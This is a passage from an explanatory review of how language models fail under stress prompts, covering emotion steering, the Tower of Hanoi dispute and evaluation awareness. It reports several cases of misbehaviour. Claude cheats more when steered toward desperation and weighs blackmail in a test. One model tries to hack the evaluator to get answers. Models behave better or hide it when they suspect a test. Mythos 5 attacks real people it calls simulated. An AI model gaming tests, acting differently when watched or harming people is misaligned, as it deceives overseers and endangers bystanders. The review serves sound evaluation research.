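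Some of the basic findings extend to smaller models. Jeong steered nine small open models, and a separate classifier detected the intended change of emotional tone in 37 of 40 tests. However, the directions for opposite emotions such as happiness and sadness pointed partly the same way in these models, whereas in Claude they opposed each other. Hong (2026) repeated the first part of the Anthropic study on Llama-3.1-8B. Nine of 11 checks succeeded, but steering behaved differently. Neither replication covers the link to cheating.

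### Does a human stress scale transfer?

For an older study, *StressPrompt* (2024), Shen, Zhao and colleagues wrote 100 prompts based on psychological theories, such as the theory that stress at work comes from high demands combined with little control. Twenty people rated how stressful each prompt was from 1 to 10, and the rounded average became its stress level. The researchers then put the prompts in the system message and gave the models standard tests.

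They report that models do best under moderate stress. This would match the Yerkes–Dodson law, the psychological principle that people perform best at moderate arousal. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The baseline system message says only that the model is a helpful assistant.

| Model | Baseline | Stress level 1 | Stress level 5 | Stress level 10 |
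|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 35.1% | 27.5% | 56.0% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 68.5% | 38.3% | 76.4% | 71.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 70.3% | 69.8% | 70.0% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.9% | 69.4% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2-72B | 81.0% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 81.1% |

Only the two Llama models' scores changed much. Each question has four options, so Llama-3-8B's 27.5% at level 1 is close to guessing. A relaxing prompt is unlikely to have made the model unable to use its knowledge of law or chemistry. It seems more likely to have affected how the model presented its answers or how the software scored them, as in the experiments of Hua and colleagues. Even the ordinary baseline prompt scored far below the 56.0% at level 5, which also points to a problem with the test.

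The evidence that high stress harms performance is even weaker. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell by only three points between levels 5 and 10, while scores under different level-10 prompts had a standard deviation of 7.7 points.

The raters agreed closely, so the scale does measure how stressful the prompts seem to people. But a stressful prompt may differ from a relaxing one in other ways, such as its length or how often it mentions work and deadlines, and any of these could affect a model. For the scale to apply to models too, the ratings would have to predict performance among prompts matched on such features, in more than one family of models. In Phi-3-mini and the Qwen2 models, the ratings barely predicted performance on MMLU.

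Shen and colleagues also found that later-layer activations differed between prompts with low and high ratings. Prompts about different situations should produce different activations, so this isn't evidence of stress either. The frustration score in *Gemma Needs Help* avoids this problem because it is a rating of what a model wrote and requires no assumptions about how the prompt affected the model.

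### A style, a functional state or something that matters morally

Distress-like text could be just a writing style that models have learned. It could also indicate a functional state, meaning an internal state that changes what the model does as well as how it writes. More speculatively, it could indicate something with moral weight, such as suffering.

The idea that Gemma's frustration is a learned style of writing explains most of the Gemma results. Base models can produce frustrated text, the frustration grows much less when Gemma can't see its earlier replies, and a small amount of training on number puzzles removes most of it. In Gemma 4, frustrated replies can accompany calm reasoning, although reasoning traces can be inaccurate.

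Steering Claude increased cheating even when the tone did not change, so style alone can't explain the results. This is good evidence for a functional state in Claude, but there is much less evidence of one in Gemma. Because the puzzles have no solution, they can't show whether frustration makes Gemma's answers worse. A better test would use hard but solvable puzzles and compare the original Gemma with the calmer version under the same rejections. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to respond to any more messages saying "Wrong" or "Incorrect", but a single example is weak evidence that rejection changes its behaviour.

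Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, object to calling Claude's states "functional emotions", the term Sofroniew and colleagues use. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross argue that Claude's directions represent the concepts of emotions and influence the output as any other feature of the context would, without reorganising how the model processes information.

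Part of this disagreement is about the word "emotion", since both sides accept that steering changed the model's behaviour. Another part could be tested by comparing the model's attention with and without steering. Goldenberg and Gross point out that a model's weights are fixed while it generates text. But its attention pattern depends on its activations, so steering with "desperate" could narrow the range of earlier text that the later layers use.

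Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The directions track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" direction was active when Claude read a desperate email from someone else, and again when it was weighing its own options. An active direction therefore doesn't show whose desperation it represents, or that anyone feels it.

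None of these experiments shows whether the models suffer. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, separates what a state does from what it is like to be in that state. Steering provides evidence about what a state does, but evidence about what it is like would have to come from a system's own reports or from indicators based on a theory of consciousness. Gemma's statements are poor evidence of this kind because they depend so heavily on the wording of the conversation and on a few hundred training examples. Soligo and colleagues leave the question open, but note that if such outputs did reflect genuine distress, there could be a moral duty to reduce it.

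### What calmer text leaves unknown

If a model has a functional state behind its distress-like text, training might remove the state or only the text. Soligo and colleagues looked for signs of either outcome in Gemma. Training only the last 20 of its 62 layers did not reduce the frustration enough, while training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training all 62. This suggests that effective training changes something well before the final choice of words.

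They also used a version of the logit lens to measure how highly about 1,200 emotion words scored in the models' middle layers. Scores for negative emotions during the same frustrated conversations peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal in the original Gemma and about 0.5 in the trained one.

This is encouraging, but the measure detects a tendency towards emotional words, which is close to what the training penalised. It could miss a state that makes the model give up or cut corners without favouring emotional language. A stronger check would be to find a "desperate" direction in Gemma using stories, as in the Claude study, and see whether activation along it still rises with each rejection after training. Steering with that direction would show whether it still affects the model's behaviour.

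The training examples also show how imprecise the frustration score is. One of the calm responses that Gemma learned to prefer scored zero, although it included the sentence "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase".

Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotion may teach it to mask its internal states. Soligo and colleagues doubt that Gemma 3 can mask its states strategically, but they consider this a greater risk in more capable models. Such training would also make a model's self-reports weaker evidence about its welfare, since a calm report might reflect only what the training rewarded.

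## What a collapse shows and what it does not

When a model fails a stress prompt, it is tempting to conclude that it lacks the ability under test. In an essay on whether language models have minds, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, set out this kind of inference in three steps. In simplified form:

1. A model with a certain ability should succeed at every task for which that ability is enough.
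2. The model fails at one of these tasks.
3. We should therefore be less confident that the model has the ability.

A failure lowers our confidence that a model has an ability, but Grzankowski and colleagues argue that one failure rarely rules the ability out, because something other than a missing ability may explain the failure better.

Their example is counting the letter r in "strawberry". A tokenizer may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the network receives three tokens rather than separate letters. The first step doesn't apply here, because a model might count well and still fail if it doesn't know how each token is spelled. The second step fails if the scoring program marks a right answer wrong, as some scoring programs did in the tests of prompt wording.

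We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a failure should change our estimate of a model's ability. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model can count. If it can, it has a 40% chance of failing a certain prompt, and if it can't, an 80% chance. One failure then halves the odds that it can count, which lowers the probability from 50% to 33%. Five failures on unrelated counting tasks would lower it to 3%. But five failures at counting letters may all come from the tokenizer, in which case they are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

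### Competence and performance

The distinction between competence and performance comes from linguistics, where competence means what a speaker knows. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, adapt the distinction so that it doesn't depend on a human notion of knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They also describe three kinds of auxiliary factor, which are factors outside the competence under test that lower performance.

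A model can fail a test because the task makes an extra demand. English speakers say "every child has studied", not "every child have studied". A tester can ask a model which sentence is better and have it reply "1" or "2", or can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The question requires the model to report a judgement about grammar, which is a different skill from using grammar correctly. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models and found that the probabilities generally gave results as good as or better than the question did. They conclude that failing the question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the rule.

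A second kind is a limit on computation. Many models solve more problems when they can generate intermediate steps, even though the steps add no outside information. Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model, Huginn, that can repeat its internal computation before producing a word. In one example, it had to fill in the missing word in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the right answer, "glow sticks".

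The third is interference from another process in the same network. Researchers have trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Some networks learned a general method but still did badly on new sums because answers they had memorised earlier interfered with it. Performance improved once further training removed the memorised answers. This is harder to show in a large language model, although the neurons that mistake a repeated word for the start of a text are arguably an example.

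Differences in test conditions can also distort comparisons between models and people. Lakretz and colleagues found that people outperformed language models on sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

Anyone can excuse any failure by claiming that the model was not tested under "ideal conditions". Millière and Rathkopf therefore require that an auxiliary task demand lower performance and be conceptually independent of the ability in question. In practice, it also seems necessary that removing the demand does not give the model the answer. Letting a model answer first and then remove the commas meets this third requirement because the model still has to write every sentence itself, but giving it a hint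 that names the right operation in an arithmetic problem does not.

### The case for judging by behaviour

Some researchers draw much stronger conclusions from failed prompts. Hu and Levy cite Katzir, who argued in 2023 that language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition, partly by asking ChatGPT which of two sentences was better formed. A wrong reply is direct evidence about what a model knows only if the model's replies fully reflect its knowledge.

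There is a serious case for this view. We accept that people know more grammar than they show because we have independent evidence of limits, such as memory, that interfere with their performance. Someone who loses track of a long sentence can reread it or work through it on paper. A language model is a fixed function from text to probabilities, so it may seem arbitrary to call some of its outputs real knowledge and others slips. Choosing whichever measurement gives the higher score would also overstate the model's ability. A user who asks which sentence is correct needs a correct reply, and the model's internal probabilities don't help if the reply is wrong.

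Whether a model has competence that its behaviour doesn't show has to be tested, and for some failures researchers have found that it does. With the same weights, a model can give a wrong answer immediately and a right one after more steps. Models have also reliably identified a conflict between instructions when asked about it and then followed the wrong instruction. In such cases, assuming that the model can succeed, but not under these conditions, predicts its future behaviour better than assuming that it can't. Where nobody has found conditions under which the model succeeds, it is simpler to treat its behaviour as its competence.

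Repeated failure with a clear pattern is evidence that a model lacks an ability. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. Nerves might explain one bad test, but not this pattern. For a language model, the evidence is strongest when failures occur across wordings and formats, persist after the tester removes each suspected auxiliary factor, and become more common as the task demands more of the ability itself.

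Even when a collapse shows that a model lacks an ability, the missing ability may be narrower than its name suggests. People often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the story is about Noah. This predictable error shows that people often fail to check a familiar name in a familiar story, not that they can't detect false premises. A pattern of errors in a model may likewise show which method it uses and where that method stops working.

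### Success can mislead too

A right answer needs the same scrutiny. The student with one good set of results might have memorised the tutor's questions. A program that looked up sums in a huge table would pass many arithmetic tests but fail on any sum missing from the table.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tested models scored lower on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition than on the 2024 one. People scored higher on the 2025 competition, which suggests that its problems were no harder. The models may have done better on the 2024 problems because those had appeared in their training data.

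Models can also earn a score without doing the task. The UK's AI Security Institute reports cheating in its capability tests and warns that its detected rates are lower bounds. In one cybersecurity test, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. If it had got in and obtained the answer, a program that checked only the answer might have recorded a success.

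However, an unfamiliar method is not necessarily a shortcut. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a model lacks a real ability if it works differently from people. A network might add numbers by a method no person uses and still add correctly in general. The test is whether the method works on new problems, including ones chosen to defeat the likely shortcuts.

### The Tower of Hanoi

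*The Illusion of Thinking* caused the best-known dispute over what a collapse shows. Shojaee and colleagues chose four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which discs of different sizes are stacked on the first of three pegs, largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The prompt stated the rules and asked for a complete list of moves, and a simulator checked each move.

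Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for the main models. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, and beyond some size it was close to zero for all five reasoning models. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time, but the models began to fail at seven or eight discs.

Two further results seemed to point to a weakness in reasoning. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models generated less reasoning, although most had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included a step-by-step algorithm for the solution, the models still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models fail to develop problem-solving skills that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

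In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the test itself had caused much of the collapse. The clearest fault was in another of the puzzles, River Crossing. Actors and their agents must cross a river by boat, and an actor may be with someone else's agent only if their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution. The test included these unsolvable versions and scored every response to them as a failure, so those scores are not evidence of what the models can or cannot do.

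Lawsen's other main objection was to the length of the answers. Solving a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with N discs takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens to write. The last column below shows how often a model would complete the list without error if it had a 99.9% chance of getting each move right, independent of the other moves.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a perfect list |
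|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost zero |

A complete answer for 15 discs would be about five times the token limit. An answer for 12 discs fits within the limit, but the prompt also told models to include the full list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning. A model that wrote the list in both its reasoning and its answer would need about 82,000 tokens, which is more than the limit.

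Token limits can't explain the failures at eight discs, though, because a 2,550-token list would fit into the budget 25 times. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before the limits and suggests that they chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

In a revised version of their study, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. They also reported that, with eight discs, the models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255. If those mistakes were illegal moves, and not just the points where the lists ended, a decision to save space doesn't explain them.

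Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. The models were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate their accuracy precisely. This shows that they could produce the algorithm, which is a standard programming exercise and probably common in their training data, but not that they could carry it out. The revised study had already separated these abilities by putting the algorithm in the prompt, and the models failed to execute it.

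### Replications

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, avoided the need for a long answer by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had just reached. They ran ten trials for each number of discs. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs, so the length of a single answer was not the whole problem.

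A model that starts from the middle of a solution has the added difficulty of working out what stage the solution has reached, which a model writing one continuous list may not need to do. Success in this test also requires every stage to be right, so small error rates add up.

On River Crossing, Gemini solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people. These puzzles have long but simple solutions. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the pattern repeats, for a total of 197 crossings with 100 pairs. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the solutions are much shorter but there are few valid choices. Gemini could write nearly 200 correct moves when each round trip was the same, but it failed on a Tower of Hanoi solution of 255 moves, in which the position keeps changing.

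Two of Shojaee and colleagues' results also suggest that the size of the puzzle affects how a model approaches it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with 12 discs. The shortest solution for 12 discs begins with the 1,023 moves of the shortest solution for ten. If Claude was following the shortest solution, it failed on moves that it could make in the smaller puzzle.

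### Reasoning failure or accumulated error

Raju and Netrapalli (2026) offer another explanation in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They suggest that attention puts a little weight on irrelevant tokens at each step. When a text contains many similar tokens, such as digits or disc numbers, these small errors tend to point in the same direction and add up. The model produces a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold.

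Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable parameters, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of directions in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this formula, using r = 0.0001, with a model that has the same accuracy at 100 steps but makes independent errors.

| Steps | Accumulating errors | Independent errors |
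|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy stays high for longer and then drops faster. On a graph, this could look like the sudden loss of an ability, even though the model's method never changes.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the labels on the ten discs so that a memorised solution would not help, and the prompt explained how to find which disc to move at each step. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of requested moves grew, closely following the formula. Raju and Netrapalli take this as evidence that the collapse comes from an accumulation of small errors rather than a failure of reasoning.

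The close fit supports their account only weakly, because they did not measure attention inside the models and many two-parameter curves can follow a smooth decline. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, although it worked when the prompt made the model use one fixed method. Better evidence comes from multiplication problems in which they labelled each digit with its place value, which should make the right digit easier to find. The labels raised Flash's accuracy above that of the stronger Pro model with an ordinary prompt. But they also changed the method of multiplication, so they may have helped for another reason.

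Both sides accept that these models made mistakes in long calculations even when given the algorithm. They disagree over whether that is a failure of reasoning or of reliability, and partly over what "reasoning" should cover. The distinction makes little difference to someone who needs 255 correct moves, but it matters a lot for predicting what else the model can do. A reliability problem should shrink when the model can check its work or run a program, while a missing ability should not.

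None of these studies tested a model released after 2025, so they can't show how many discs the leading models of late 2026 can manage, or establish eight discs as a limit for language models in general.

### Collapse in a single conversation

Users sometimes post conversations in which a model seems to lose track of its identity or the discussion. In one case, a user had a version of GPT-4 play a simulated agent in a security test, then repeatedly sent only the word "fail". After the first "fail", the model stopped playing the role. The user described its later replies as increasingly disoriented and suggested that similar loops could disrupt therapy bots and other role-playing systems.

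*DeepSeek Collapse Under Reflective Adversarial Pressure*, a forum post, describes a conversation in which a DeepSeek model tried to classify the user. After five prompts, the model called the conversation "unmodelable" and put the user in an "unclassifiable entity tier". The post attributes this to a collapse of the model's "internal scaffolding".

These conversations may well have happened as described, but they are evidence of very little else. Each user reports one conversation, so we can't tell how often the same messages would have the same effect. People are also more likely to post strange conversations. Neither user ran a matched conversation with a neutral word in place of "fail", or with five ordinary questions in place of the five prompts. Neither set a rule in advance for what would count as a collapse. Nobody examined the activations, so talk of internal scaffolding is a guess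 based on the text. The DeepSeek post doesn't include the prompts, though the user offers to share them.

The simplest explanation of the first case is that the model took "fail" as a verdict. Someone who is told "fail" during a test might reasonably assume that the test is over, drop the role and ask what went wrong. If the only reply is "fail" again, they have no good way to respond, and their successive guesses can look like disorientation. In the second case, the model may have been matching the tone of a conversation about how hard the user was to classify, and the phrase "unclassifiable entity tier" sounds like something from a story.

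An experiment could settle the first case fairly cheaply. A tester would begin the same role-play 400 times and continue it in four ways, 100 times each:

- The user sends "fail".
- The user sends an unrelated word, such as "table".
- The user sends "continue".
- The user sends "fail", but the opening instructions explain that the word is another character's line and that the role-play goes on.

Raters who don't know which version they are reading would decide whether each reply stays in the role. If the model usually drops the role after "fail" but keeps it when the instructions explain the word, it misunderstood the user. If "table" has the same effect as "fail", the model is responding to the abruptness of the message, not to rejection. There would be evidence that the model has trouble maintaining the role only if it keeps dropping it despite the explanation. The tester could then repeat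 "fail" ten times, ask the model to resume the role, and question it about the character. Correct answers would show that the information had been available all along.

The study of Gemma's frustration used comparisons of this kind to trace much of the escalation to the model's own earlier replies.

### When the prompt looks like a test

Many stress prompts look artificial. People rarely ask a chatbot to move ten discs between pegs or send it a problem about a baker's brother, so a model may treat such a prompt as a test. In UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

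That figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. The model may have considered the possibility that it was being tested without believing it. If it has the same suspicion just as often in ordinary use, the suspicion doesn't help it distinguish tests from real conversations, so we would need the corresponding figure for real conversations to interpret the 96%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) separates awareness, which is recognising a test, from invariance, which is behaving the same way whether or not the model thinks it is in one. A perfectly invariant model could recognise every test without making the results misleading.

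Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 for signs of awareness inside the network. According to cheema, 43% of the transcripts were scored as showing awareness that appeared to shape a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic published little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), models faced a task that they could appear to complete by taking a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line to the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark, cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and a control line of similar length about something else would help to show whether the mention of a benchmark caused the drop. If the effect is real, Fable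 5.2 will look more honest in tests it recognises than it is in use.

A tester can't rely on a model to mention that it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, states that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. A model's activations can also distinguish tests from real use without any sign of this in its text. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate test prompts from real-world ones using the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. The probes succeeded, though they may partly have been detecting differences in wording.

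Most of this evidence concerns misconduct, where a model could have a reason to behave better in a test. For ordinary accuracy, the direction of the effect is harder to guess. If a model recognises a trick question, it may look for the irrelevant detail and make fewer errors than it would with a cluttered document from a user. But if it takes the prompt for homework, it may assume that every number matters and make more errors. Testers can address this by taking some prompts from real use and running the artificial ones with and without signs of a test.

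A failure also still counts when the model suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, during a UK AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model frequently reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

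### From one failure to a cause

The claims below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. Most need the evidence for the earlier claims as well as their own. The fifth is an exception, because a failure can be common in use and have a known mechanism even though the model has the ability.

1. This prompt failed once. The tester needs the exact input and output, the model version and settings, and a check that the answer is really wrong.
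2. This prompt often makes the model fail. This takes repeated runs in new conversations, including the runs in which nothing went wrong.
3. This feature of the prompt causes the failures. A matched prompt without the feature has to fail less often over the same number of runs.
4. The feature causes failures on this kind of task. The effect has to appear across many different problems that played no part in finding it, and someone has to check that the change left the right answer alone.
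5. The model lacks the ability. Failures have to persist across formats after the tester removes each plausible auxiliary factor, and to increase as the task demands more of the ability.
6. The failure happens in ordinary use. The tester needs a representative sample of real requests and a count of the failures among them, or at least evidence that the model behaves the same way when a prompt doesn't look like a test.
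7. This internal state predicts the failure. A probe has to outperform a good classifier that sees only the text, on new kinds of prompt.
8. This mechanism causes the failure in the test. Changing the mechanism has to prevent failures, while random changes of the same size do not, and the model's other abilities should survive. Disabling four attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B came close to this standard for one kind of irrelevant detail in physics problems.
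9. This mechanism causes the failure in use. The same change has to prevent failures on real requests, in the model that people are actually using. For closed models, usually only the developer can run this test.
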